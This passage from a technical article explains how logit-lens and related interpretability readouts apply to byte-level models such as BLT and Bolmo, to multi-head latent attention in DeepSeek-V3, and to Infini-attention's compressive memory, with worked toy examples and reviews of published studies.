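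One can measure the contribution of the global vectors by running the decoder on the correct bytes with global vectors from an unrelated text. Suppose the text is "The capital of Colombia is ", and the decoder gives "B" a probability of 0.8 with the correct vectors and 0.1 with the unrelated ones. The correct vectors raise the log-probability by log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1 nats. For the next letter, "o", the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8, a gain of only 0.17 nats. Reporting these gains instead of the raw probabilities separates the contribution of the global vectors from what the decoder can do alone.

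There is indirect evidence that the decoder can predict many bytes without an updated global vector. Drafting past the patch boundary reduced estimated memory traffic by up to 77% without changing the final text. A reduction that large is possible only if the full model accepts many of the drafted bytes. The result doesn't show how much the drafting relies on the old global vector and how much on the preceding bytes. The baseline with unrelated vectors would measure this.

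Another version of BLT from the same paper might give cleaner readings. Its decoder fills in a block of masked bytes at once, and every masked position attends to the last global vector. On the first step, none of the new bytes are visible, so the "r" in "Mars" cannot help predict the "s". The readings would resemble those from EvaByte's heads, with a separate distribution for each byte position. The decoder still has access to the text before the block, so the baseline is needed here too.

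The closest experiment on a real model is the coda lens that Lu and colleagues applied to Huginn, although Huginn's closing layers have no separate channel that delivers the input text. No one appears to have tried the equivalent on BLT. The coda lens gave unreliable results within a loop, and a BLT version may also be unreliable because BLT's decoder has likewise learned to read only the final global layer.

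### Training a map from patches to words

One can avoid the decoder by training a linear classifier that predicts a word from a global vector:

P_ℓ(word) = softmax( A_ℓ g_ℓ + b_ℓ )

A_ℓ has one row for each word the researcher wants to recognise, so it supplies the dictionary that the model lacks. The classifier could identify the word the patch belongs to, as in the word-recovery study, or predict the next word. Either way, it would output a ranked list of words for each patch and layer.

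The first difficulty is choosing the correct answer for each patch. In "George R.R. Martin", one patch contains a single letter and another contains most of the full name. Using the word in which the patch ends might work. The problem is smaller in a version of BLT that starts a new patch after every space, but Pagnoni and colleagues found that this version performed worse than the entropy-based one.

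A classifier could identify the current word without help from the global transformer. Before the local encoder's first layer, BLT adds to each byte an embedding for every sequence of three to eight bytes that ends there. A short word such as "France" therefore has its own embedding from the start, except in the occasional case where two sequences share a table entry. High accuracy at global layer 10 would be little evidence that the global transformer helps identify the word if the same kind of classifier did just as well on the patch vectors that enter it.

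For the next word, a good baseline is a classifier that receives only the last few bytes of text.

The decoder affects how to interpret the classifier's results, even though the classifier doesn't use it. Because the decoder reads the bytes directly, the global vectors don't have to store every detail of the text. If a classifier fails to find a word's spelling in them, the model may still have access to it. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) found that models which group bytes do consistently worse than flat byte models on tasks such as manipulating letters. When they separated the effects of attention and feed-forward sublayers, they found that attention between bytes was the main mechanism. Information about individual letters may therefore pass mostly through the local modules, where a readout of the global transformer would miss it.

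There seems to be no published classifier of this kind for BLT's global states. Anyone who trains one would also need a causal test, such as erasing a word's direction from the global vectors and measuring the change in the decoder's output. The change may be small if the decoder can restore the word from the bytes.

### Bolmo and its two kinds of boundary

A byte-level model converted from an ordinary language model offers another possibility, because the original vocabulary still exists. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted two models from the Allen Institute for AI into byte-level models. The larger one, Bolmo 7B, keeps the transformer layers of Olmo 3 7B as its global model and replaces the parts that handled tokens.

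On the input side, each byte receives its own embedding plus the embedding of the longest Olmo token that ends at that byte. A local encoder with a single recurrent layer processes these vectors. A boundary predictor places the end of each patch by comparing the states of two neighbouring bytes. The state of the patch's last byte becomes the input to the global model.

The boundary predictor looks one byte ahead, unlike those in most similar models, because Olmo's tokenizer also uses later text. For example, Minixhofer and colleagues would want a boundary after "flower" in "the flowerbed" but not in "the flowers". A predictor that has read only "flower" can't distinguish these cases. With one more byte it can, and it agrees with Olmo's tokenizer on more than 99% of bytes.

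When Bolmo generates text, the next byte does not exist yet, so the output has to mark the boundaries. Bolmo therefore has 512 output items, two for each byte. One means the byte alone, and the other means the byte followed by the end of a patch. In the earlier example with "the", "to" and "a", the readout for the first byte would now be "t, patch continues" at 0.5 and "a, patch ends" at 0.5. The second item identifies the complete word "a" and excludes words such as "and". The probability of "the" becomes

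P(t, continues) · P(h, continues | t) · P(e, ends | th) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3

If the patches match Olmo's tokens, this product corresponds directly to the probability that Olmo would give to the token "the".

Minixhofer and colleagues removed Olmo's unembedding because they found no practical way to build it into the new output. To get from a global vector to a byte, Bolmo adds the latest global vector to a projection of each byte's encoder state, passes the sum through four recurrent layers, and then applies the matrix with 512 rows.

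In Bolmo, all these vectors have the same size, so a program that skips the decoder and applies the final matrix directly to a global vector will run without an error, as it would with BERT. The usual last-layer comparison should reveal the mistake.

The readouts for BLT also apply to Bolmo. Running Bolmo's decoder on an earlier global state has the same weakness, because the encoder's byte states are added directly into the decoder. A classifier for the current word would be even more misleading, because the input already includes Olmo's token embeddings.

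### Borrowing the old unembedding

The alternative is to take Olmo's final norm and unembedding from the original model and apply them to Bolmo's global states:

BorrowedLens(g_ℓ) = W_U^Olmo norm^Olmo(g_ℓ)

This would give a ranked list of Olmo's tokens for each patch and layer, as the logit lens does for Olmo itself. It requires no training or further forward passes. It also bypasses the decoder, so the decoder's access to the bytes cannot add anything to the reading.

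The reliability of the logit lens on Bolmo depends on how much the conversion from Olmo changed the global layers. In the first of two training stages, Minixhofer and colleagues froze Olmo's layers and trained only the new parts. The local encoder learned to produce inputs that have the same effect as Olmo's token embeddings, measured after four global layers. The decoder received Olmo's own final states and learned to give each patch the probability that Olmo gives the corresponding token.

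After stage 1, using the borrowed unembedding is well justified because the global layers are exactly Olmo's, their inputs are close to those Olmo would receive, and the decoder has learned to reproduce the output of W_U applied to the final state. The lens should therefore work about as well as it does on Olmo and share any faults it has there.

Stage 2 trained all the parameters on 39.3 billion tokens of text. The loss now covered only the boundaries and the next byte, with no term to keep the global states readable by Olmo's unembedding matrix, W_U^Olmo. The decoder could adapt to any change in the global model's coordinates, but W_U^Olmo stayed fixed.

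One result suggests that the coordinates did not change much. Minixhofer and colleagues computed the weight differences between the layers of an instruction-trained Olmo 3 and those of its base model, then added them to Bolmo's global layers. Bolmo's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. Weight changes computed for one model would be unlikely to work so well in the other if the two used very different coordinates. But the experiment tested whether the layers still work together, not whether W_U can decode them. The researchers also note that this kind of transfer does not always succeed.

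One can check the borrowed lens directly at the last global layer by taking its highest-ranked tokens, computing Bolmo's actual probability for each with the product above, and comparing the results with the lens's output. Agreement would support using the lens at earlier layers as much as it would in an ordinary model. Disagreement could mean that the coordinates have drifted or that the decoder uses the bytes to change the prediction. Repeating the comparison on a model saved after stage 1, when the coordinates cannot yet have drifted, would help distinguish these explanations.

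If drift is the problem, a trained correction like the tuned lens could map Bolmo's states back to Olmo's coordinates. It should be trained to match Bolmo's own probabilities for whole patches, because training it on Olmo's predictions would make the lens output resemble Olmo's even where Bolmo predicts a different next word.

The borrowed vocabulary also stops matching the patches if they become longer than Olmo's tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues trained faster versions by merging neighbouring tokens into larger patches, so a global vector has to help predict several tokens at once. W_U^Olmo might still pick out the first of them, but training gives no reason to expect this.

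No one seems to have tested a borrowed unembedding on Bolmo. This is probably the best of the three readouts to try first, because it allows a layer-by-layer comparison with Olmo on the same text. If both models show "Mars" at layer 20, the conversion has most likely preserved that step. If only Olmo does, one can look for the same information in Bolmo with a classifier before concluding that Bolmo works differently.

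The case for borrowing is weaker for other converted models. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, the BLT researchers also initialised a model from an existing language model but then trained it as if from scratch, so there was no stage that tied the new decoder to the old output. Akylzhanov (2026), in *KazByte*, proposes to build a byte-level interface around Qwen2.5-7B for text in Kazakh, which Qwen's tokenizer cuts into many small pieces. The first stage would keep Qwen's layers frozen, and an optional loss would pull the states at selected layers towards those that Qwen computes from ordinary tokens:

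loss = next-byte loss + α Σ_ℓ ‖ g_ℓ − g_ℓ^Qwen ‖²

A term like this would help the borrowed lens more directly than anything in Bolmo's second stage, because it keeps the intermediate states close to ones that Qwen's unembedding may be able to decode. KazByte is so far only a design, with no published results. It would set its patch boundaries by entropy, as BLT does, so many patches would not correspond to any Qwen token. Matching the states therefore requires averaging or otherwise combining Qwen's states over each patch, and Qwen's unembedding was never trained to decode such combinations.

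## Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeek-V2 and kept in DeepSeek-V3, changes how attention stores earlier text. Unlike byte-level models, models with MLA have the same kind of output as ordinary language models. During generation, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. This cache becomes very large on long texts. MLA shrinks it by storing one short vector per token and layer, the KV latent c_KV, from which every attention head rebuilds its keys and values.

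The ordinary logit lens still works on the residual stream of such a model. Decoding the latent itself takes a different formula.

### How heads rebuild keys and values

Let x be the normalised residual stream that enters an attention sublayer at one position. For head i, MLA computes

c_KV = RMSNorm( W_DKV x )

k_i = [ W_UK,i c_KV ; k_R ], with k_R = RoPE( W_KR x )

v_i = W_UV,i c_KV

W_DKV compresses the state into a latent, which W_UK,i and W_UV,i expand into head i's key and value. The semicolon joins two vectors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* leaves the RMSNorm out of its equations and mentions it separately among the model's settings.

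The second part of the key, k_R, encodes position and is the same for all heads. RoPE, or rotary position embedding, rotates a key or query by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the match between the two depends on how far apart they are. The model computes the query's corresponding content and position parts from a compressed query latent, c_Q.

Position needs its own key because of a shortcut that saves computation. The content part of the match between a query and a key is

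( W_UQ,i c_Q ) · ( W_UK,i c_KV ) = c_Qᵀ ( W_UQ,iᵀ W_UK,i ) c_KV

The product in the last brackets never changes, so software can compute it once and compare queries with the latents directly. RoPE would put a rotation between the two matrices, and that rotation depends on the distance between the tokens. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) explains that MLA therefore does not apply RoPE to the compressed part and adds a small extra key for position.

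According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), the value matrices allow the same shortcut on the output side. The software may therefore never compute the values of individual heads, in which case an analyst who wants to record them has to multiply the latents by W_UV,i separately.

DeepSeek-V3 has these sizes:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Layers | 61 |
| Residual stream | 7,168 |
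| Attention heads per layer | 128 |
| Content key and value of each head | 128 each |
| KV latent | 512 |
| Shared position key | 64 |
| Query latent | 1,536 |

The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. Storing separate keys and values for 128 heads of dimension 128 would take 32,768.

### The residual stream stays the same

Each head multiplies its weighted average of the values by its own output matrix W_O,i, and the model adds the results to the residual stream as in any other transformer. The final norm and unembedding are also standard, and the module that predicts an extra token can be removed.

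The ordinary lens therefore applies between layers without change. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes the lens's assumption that the remaining layers contribute nothing, and this assumption doesn't depend on how a layer computes its contribution.

Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) shows that such a model can be rewritten as MLA by splitting its key and value matrices into a compressing and an expanding factor. The derivation uses a simplified MLA without RoPE and with separate latents for keys and values. The rewritten model computes the same function, so its hidden states and logit lens readings stay the same unless further training changes the weights.

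Some newer designs combine MLA with changes to the residual stream. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as using MLA alongside another attention mechanism and replacing the running sum of layer outputs with attention residuals. Applying the logit lens to Kimi K3 therefore requires the formula for attention residuals, regardless of what its attention layers store.

*KVPath* (2026) proposes ResMLA, a variant in which each layer adds an update to the previous layer's latent instead of compressing the residual stream from scratch. Skipping the later layers still gives the logit lens formula, but those layers could also use information that is only in the accumulated latent, where the lens can't detect it.

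### Lens results on full-size models

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) provide the most detailed evidence from full-size models in *Reading Between the Dots*. They applied the ordinary logit lens to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, an MLA model with about a trillion, both reduced to 4-bit precision. Each prompt contained a question followed by meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. The filler often improved accuracy, for example from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3 on small systems of equations.

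One task was to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). Brauer and colleagues decoded the residual stream at every layer and filler position and looked at the highest-ranked number. The first recalled number appeared early in the filler and the second later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two recalled numbers were still readable but the sum was missing.

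Considering only numbers makes the lens look cleaner than it is, because it ignores any other tokens that rank higher. Brauer and colleagues therefore also ran a version that did not use the correct answers. It subtracted the average reading over many examples, to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, and combined what remained across positions. The hidden value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the model and task. When another language model picked from the top 50 tokens, the best results were 82% to 94%.

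In DeepSeek-V3, the two facts and the sum were clearest at the same layers and positions with a fitted Jacobian lens as with the logit lens, and the two lenses' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. On these tasks, the logit lens needed no correction for drifting coordinates at those layers and positions.

The evidence on Kimi K3 is more limited. Fireworks AI, a company that sells access to the model, fitted a Jacobian lens on 14 short passages and tried it on ten prompts. For "(4+17)*2+7", the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the model wrote either. In another test, the model copied the same sentence twice, first while told to concentrate on arithmetic and then while told to concentrate on citrus fruits. Words for the assigned topic appeared in the lens's top ten at most positions, while words for the other topic never did.

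That contrast is more informative than Fireworks AI's overall score, in which all 20 lists of expected words produced a match. The company chose the lists using Kimi's own readouts, and a list counted as a match if just one of its words appeared at any sampled layer and position. The fitting took 592 GPU-hours because each passage needed 7,168 backward passes.

The repository page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* has Jacobian lenses, fitted on 25 prompts, for another DeepSeek model, but no results. That model uses hyper-connections, so anyone applying a lens to it must also decide how to combine the streams. No comparable lens study seems to have been published for a full-size GLM model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

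The interpretability company Goodfire runs Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs. According to its *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, it records the residual stream after each feed-forward sublayer, when the GPUs have already merged their partial results.

### Transplanting the cache

The lens readings show that the stream at the filler positions contains the intermediate values, but not that the model uses them. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues used activation patching on the KV cache. They took 500 pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", where both questions in a pair added the same number to different facts, and copied the cache at the filler positions from one run into the other.

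With 100 dots of filler, the answer to the first question rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the second run's predictions, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. On the systems of equations, the corresponding answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 and came first in 6.4% of cases. Most of the answers that changed were wrong in some other way.

In an MLA model, everything in this cache except the position key comes from c_KV. The latents at the filler positions therefore carry information that affects the answer. The experiment copied whole caches, so it doesn't show which part of a latent mattered or what any single head read from it.

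### From the latent to the vocabulary

The latent c_KV can't be multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix W_U because their dimensions don match. In DeepSeek-V3, the latent has 512 numbers, while each row of W_U has 7,168. Padding the latent with zeros would make the multiplication possible, but the scores would be meaningless because the latent's coordinates don't correspond to those of the residual stream.

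The coordinates of the latent are arbitrary. If we fold the latent norm's learned gains into the expanding matrices, apply the same rotation to every latent, and undo that rotation in the expanding matrices, all keys and values stay the same, and so does the model's output. A single coordinate of c_KV therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the heads use it.

The way from the latent to the vocabulary runs through a head. Head i at position t gives the earlier position j an attention weight α_i,t,j, turns that position's latent into a value, and writes the weighted value into the stream:

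write from j to t = α_i,t,j W_O,i W_UV,i c_KV,j

Applying the output head's last step gives the contribution to the token scores:

contribution to logits = ( α_i,t,j / s_t ) W′_U W_O,i W_UV,i c_KV,j

Here W′_U is the unembedding with the final norm's gains multiplied in, and s_t is the number by which the final norm divides the last state at position t. The product W′_U W_O,i W_UV,i is a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token and 512 columns. It serves as head i's unembedding for the latent.

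If we hold the attention weights and s_t fixed, each position's contribution is linear in c_KV, and the contributions from all positions sum exactly to the head's direct attribution. We can therefore measure how much each earlier token's latent added to the answer's score.

The toy model with tokens A, B and C shows how this differs from the ordinary lens. In this example there are no norms, and the latent is a single number, the first coordinate of the stream minus the second. At an earlier position the stream is (2, 1), so the latent is 1. A head doubles the latent and writes the result into the second coordinate with an attention weight of 0.5. It therefore writes (0, 1), which adds 0 to the logit of A, 1 to B and −1 to C. The head's output raises only B, although the ordinary lens ranks A first at that earlier position.

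Similar readouts already exist for attention heads. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, lists heads among the objects that researchers project onto the vocabulary, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an "attention lens" that trains translators for head outputs. MLA changes only the starting point of the readout. There seems to be no published test of the map from c_KV on a real model.

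The result lists the tokens whose scores a head would raise directly if it attended to that position, so it is also not a prediction. If no later query matches the position, the attention weight is near zero and the position adds almost nothing to those scores through that head. The list also omits anything the head writes for later layers to process, which may be most of its output in the lower half of a network. W_U may also be the wrong matrix for decoding the head's output into tokens there. A natural correction would be to insert the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ between W′_U and W_O,i.

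The attribution holds the attention weights fixed, but the latent c_KV supplies the keys as well as the values. Erasing a direction from c_KV can therefore change which positions a head attends to, and the effect on the output will then differ from the attribution. Changing only what the heads write requires editing the values after the model expands them from c_KV.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) extends the idea of a fixed input by writing a model's entire computation on one text as an equivalent linear map. It demonstrates this on model families including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, none of which uses MLA. Such a map would include the indirect effects that the formula above leaves out, but only for that text.

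### What the norms change

The map is linear in the normalised latent c_KV, not in the raw output of W_DKV. Doubling the raw output leaves c_KV unchanged, so the size of that output has no effect on the content keys or the values. Anyone who records the latent before the norm has to normalise it before applying the map.

The attention sublayer also normalises the stream before compressing it, which divides both the stream and the resulting latent by the same number, but the latent's own norm cancels this division. Splitting c_KV into the parts that different earlier layers wrote therefore requires holding only the latent norm's divisor fixed. In the published equations, the position key has no such norm after it, so the first divisor still affects its part of the query-key match.

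At the other end, s_t has to come from the model's actual final state, as in any direct attribution.

### What the rank limit implies

In DeepSeek-V3, each head's value vector has 128 dimensions, so the matrix that maps the latent to the vocabulary through one head has a rank of at most 128. At least 384 of the latent's 512 dimensions therefore have no effect on that head's value, though they may affect other heads' values or help form keys. An empty or meaningless reading from one head is thus weak evidence of what the latent contains.

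The limit also restricts the possible rankings. The toy latent has one dimension, so the head can only add a multiple of one fixed pattern to the scores. Positive latents favour B, negative ones favour C, and A can never come first. A head in DeepSeek-V3 can combine up to 128 patterns, for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Some token always ranks first, even if the latent contains nothing relevant, so a useful check is to compare the list with those for latents from unrelated texts.

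Ordinary attention with heads of the same size would also limit each head to 128 dimensions, but its 128 separate value matrices could in principle together pass on all 7,168 dimensions of the residual stream. In MLA, the values of all heads in a layer come from the same 512 dimensions.

Grouped-query attention also compresses values. According to Meng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B has four value heads of 128 dimensions each, which also gives 512 value dimensions, for a residual stream of 3,584. Grouped-query models would therefore be a better comparison for MLA than models in which every head has its own keys and values.

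Whatever W_DKV discards at one layer remains in the stream. Another layer has its own W_DKV and may pass it on.

### Probing the latent of a small model

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained an MLA model with 114 million parameters to find out what information a latent keeps. The model has 24 layers, eight heads per layer, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional latent. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

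They then trained linear probes on 100 story passages of 128 tokens each, once with the latent as input and once with the residual stream. At layer 12, the probes had these accuracies on held-out tokens:

| Property | From the latent | From the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Identity of the current token | 73.4% | 96.5% |
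| Position in the passage, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent does much worse on the next token, which fits its role. It has to keep only what this and later positions may retrieve, because a position's own prediction stays in its residual stream. The residual stream is therefore the better place to read provisional predictions.

Some of the loss could come from size alone, since the latent has a quarter of the stream's dimensions. A random projection of the stream to 128 dimensions would show how much a probe loses without any learned selection. The perfect match on characters also needs a baseline, because a probe that always predicted "no" would also score 95.5% if 4.5% of the tokens were characters.

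The position row does not support the conclusion by S and colleagues that the latent is a pure representation of content and that the model discards position from it. The probe on the latent picks the correct position bin about three and a half times as often as chance, which is 6.25% for 16 bins. With about 2,560 held-out tokens, random variation around chance would be about half a percentage point if the tokens were independent.

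The latent's 21.7% accuracy is 15.5 points above chance, half the stream's 31-point advantage. The researchers nevertheless call it "barely above chance" and warn that the stream's 37.2% is a weak baseline. Across the eight layers they probed, the latent's accuracy ranged from 13% to 22%, at least twice chance in every layer.

This result also doesn't prove that the latent encodes position itself. Stories tend to begin in similar ways, so a probe could infer an early position from the words. A probe on the token embeddings alone would measure how well position can be inferred this way. The safer conclusion is that the latent carries less linearly readable information about position than the residual stream does, though it may hold more in a form that linear probes can't detect.

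The study also found that, on average, 59 of the compression's 128 directions account for 99% of the squared strength of W_DKV, ranging from 44 at layer 6 to 88 at layer 15. So a map to the vocabulary may have a lower effective rank than the nominal limit. But a direction that is weak in the weights can still matter if the stream varies strongly along it.

All five induction heads found, which continue repeated sequences, were in layer 12. S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent causes these heads to form in one layer. They had no standard-attention model of the same size and training to compare against, so the cause could equally be the data or chance. All the results come from a single training run and from simple stories, and DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,800 times larger than the model they studied.

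Their measure of which layers matter is only correlational. They added noise to the embeddings of three early tokens, measured how much the latent changed at each layer, and multiplied this by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest. But the drop is the same for every layer, so a layer whose latent changed a lot would score highly even if no head used that latent.

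S and colleagues acknowledge this and propose restoring the clean latent at one layer of the noisy run and measuring how much of the prediction recovers. The same experiment would test the vocabulary map. Suppose the map attributes part of the correct token's score to a particular latent. Restoring only the values computed from that latent, with the attention weights held fixed, should then recover that part of the score at the output, apart from what later layers add or remove.

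## Infini-attention and its compressive memory

Multi-head latent attention reduces what a model stores for each token, but the cache still grows with the text. Infini-attention instead adds the keys and values of all earlier text into a matrix of fixed size, called a compressive memory. Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal of Google proposed the design in *Leave No Context Behind* (2024) for texts of up to a million tokens. The logit lens still works on the residual stream of such a model, but it can't show which earlier text a retrieved vector came from.

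### Storing, retrieving and mixing

The model cuts the text into segments, for example of 2,048 tokens, and each head uses ordinary attention within a segment. For the memory, the head passes every number in its keys and queries through a function that makes it positive:

φ(x) = x + 1 if x > 0, and e^x otherwise

At the end of segment s, the head adds the segment's keys and values to a matrix M and the keys alone to a vector z:

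M_s = M_{s−1} + Σ_t φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

z_s = z_{s−1} + Σ_t φ(k_t)

Each product φ(k_t) v_tᵀ is a matrix that links one token's key to its value. A token in segment s with query q retrieves

a_mem = M_{s−1}ᵀ φ(q) / ( z_{s−1} · φ(q) )

The division by z_{s−1} · φ(q) normalises the result. The head retrieves before it stores, so the memory covers only earlier segments. A gate g then mixes the retrieved vector with the result of ordinary attention within the segment:

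a = g a_mem + (1 − g) a_local, with g = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The design adds only one parameter to each head, the number β. After training, β is the same for every token and text.

If each key and value has 128 numbers, one head's memory takes 128 × 128 + 128 = 16,512 numbers. A model with 12 layers of eight heads stores about 1.6 million in total, however long the text is.

A second version uses the delta rule, which stores only what the memory doesn't already return:

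M_s = M_{s−1} + Σ_t φ(k_t) ( v_t − r_t )ᵀ

Here r_t is what the old memory returns when k_t serves as the query. The vector z grows as before. Suppose the memory holds one value, (4, 0), and the next segment repeats the same key and value. The plain rule doubles both M and z, so the memory still returns (4, 0). The delta rule leaves M unchanged but doubles z, so the memory returns (2, 0). The length of a retrieved vector is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the memory stores a value. The two versions performed almost equally, with perplexities of 9.65 and 9.67 on a collection of books.

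### What the ordinary lens still reads

The head writes the mixed vector into the residual stream in the usual way, so the lens formula needs no change.

Lens results on other models with a fixed-size memory are encouraging. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV-v4. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. At Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

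The lens can't show anything that the current position has not yet retrieved. Suppose an early segment contains the passkey 9054 and the question about it comes in a later segment. Each layer has its own memory, so the digits may be in layer 8's memory while the lens shows no trace of them after layer 7. In an ordinary transformer, one could look for the digits in the cached keys and values of the earlier tokens, but Infini-attention keeps only M and z once a segment is over.

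### How the sum hides its sources

Take a memory with two entries. After φ, their keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their values are (4, 0) and (0, 4). (The function never returns exactly 0, but it comes very close for strongly negative inputs.) A query that equals (3, 1) after φ retrieves

( 3 · (4, 0) + 1 · (0, 4) ) / (3 + 1) = (3, 1)

A memory that holds only the value (3, 1) also returns (3, 1), whatever the query, because the match between query and key cancels in the division. The head writes the same vector into the stream in both cases, so the lens can't distinguish a blend of two passages from a single passage.

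A different query, (1, 3), would distinguish these two memories because it retrieves (1, 3) from the first and (3, 1) from the second. But some histories leave identical memories. If two tokens share the key (1, 1), storing the values (4, 0) and (0, 4) produces the same M and z as storing (2, 2) twice. The plain rule also discards the order of the entries. Munkhdalai and colleagues apply position encodings only in the local attention, so any information about order has to come from the content of the keys and values.

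Other fixed-size memories avoid this problem by keeping entries apart. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes one with separate slots. When a model with this memory reproduced a hidden six-digit number, the researchers could list the slots it read and show the text associated with each.

With Infini-attention's plain rule, anyone who records the keys and values during the run can still recover the sources. The retrieved vector is a weighted average of the stored values:

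a_mem = Σ_j w_j v_j, with w_j = φ(q)·φ(k_j) / Σ_i φ(q)·φ(k_i)

In the example, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Recording everything gives up the saving that the memory was designed for, but it is feasible for a few heads, since a million tokens take 256 million numbers per head.

Researchers have rewritten other recurrent models in a similar way. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) derives token-to-token attention matrices for Mamba, and *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) does the same for models such as RWKV and Griffin. *LaTIM* (2025) points out that the first version of Mamba has a separate attention matrix for every channel, or about 49,000 in a model with 370 million parameters. An Infini-attention model with 12 layers of eight heads has 96, one per head.

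Under the delta rule, every later segment subtracts part of what the memory held, so a weight can be negative and the weights need not sum to 1. *DeltaTrace* (2026) addresses a similar problem in Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that also corrects its memory as it writes. *DeltaTrace* passes each token's contribution backward through all the intervening updates. The same approach should work for Infini-attention, though no one seems to have tried it.

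### Reading memory and local attention separately

The gate combines the two results by addition, so each head's direct attribution splits exactly into two parts:

memory part = ( g / s_t ) W′_U W_O,i a_mem

local part = ( (1 − g) / s_t ) W′_U W_O,i a_local

W_O,i, W′_U and s_t have the same meaning as in the readout of a KV latent.

This example reuses the toy model with tokens A, B and C, without norms and with an identity output matrix. The memory returns (3, 1), local attention returns (0, 2), and the gate is 0.25.

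| Part | Vector written | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Local attention | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum | (0.75, 1.75) | 0.75 | 1.75 | −2.5 |

The head as a whole favours B. Only the separate readout reveals that the earlier segments favoured A.

The calculation is easy to add to existing code. Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024), which describes an attempt to reproduce Infini-attention, includes code in which the two vectors are separate variables just before the gate mixes them. The calculation should keep the gate and the shared divisor s_t, because normalising each part separately would cancel the gate's effect.

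*VISIT* (2023) applies the logit lens to what attention heads retrieve in ordinary transformers, but no one seems to have published a lens study of Infini-attention, so the split is untested.

The main difficulty is that the memory returns a result even when nothing stored matches the query. Under the plain rule, every stored token has a positive weight and the weights sum to 1, so the result is always a weighted average of everything stored. As with KV latents, a fair baseline is the same readout from an unrelated text.

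Depth may also be a problem. *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small 12-layer model, trained at Huawei, in which the heads in the first three layers strongly favoured the memory and deeper layers relied almost entirely on local attention. A readout in those early layers would probably need the averaged Jacobian to correct it.

With recorded keys and values, one can divide the memory part further. Token j contributes

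( g w_j / s_t ) W′_U W_O,i v_j

to the scores. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tested a closely related formula on Gated DeltaNet. It predicts how one small addition to the memory changes a token's logit later on. The prediction multiplies three quantities: how much of the addition survives the layer's forgetting, how well the later query matches it, and how far it points toward the token. At one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes, across eight learned additions.

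It failed on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and on Mamba-2, where it predicted worse than a constant guess. Even on the small model, a second test gave weaker results. Young calculated which addition should raise the logit of a chosen token and applied it at a single position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. Infini-attention's plain rule has no forgetting step, which simplifies the formula, but the indirect effects through later layers remain.

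### Querying the memory with chosen keys

Researchers can look for content that no token has retrieved yet by supplying their own query and decoding the result with the same matrices. In the two-entry example, the query (1, 0) returns (4, 0), which the toy unembedding decodes as A, and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 4), which it decodes as B.

A real query has perhaps 128 entries, and the model would never produce most of the possible combinations, so it makes sense to take queries from a real prompt. To look for a passkey, one could run the question "What is the pass key?", record each head's query, and apply it to the memory from the end of an earlier segment. The model should have an unrelated memory while recording the queries, because otherwise the lower layers may retrieve the passkey and the queries in higher layers could already contain it.

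Clean retrieval also requires stored keys that barely overlap. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Pushing the Limits of the Compressive Memory Introduced in Infini-Attention*, Kesküll (2024) notes that a memory with 128-dimensional keys should in theory be full after 128 distinct keys. A single segment of 2,048 tokens far exceeds that limit. Kesküll argues that memories can hold much more in practice because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal.

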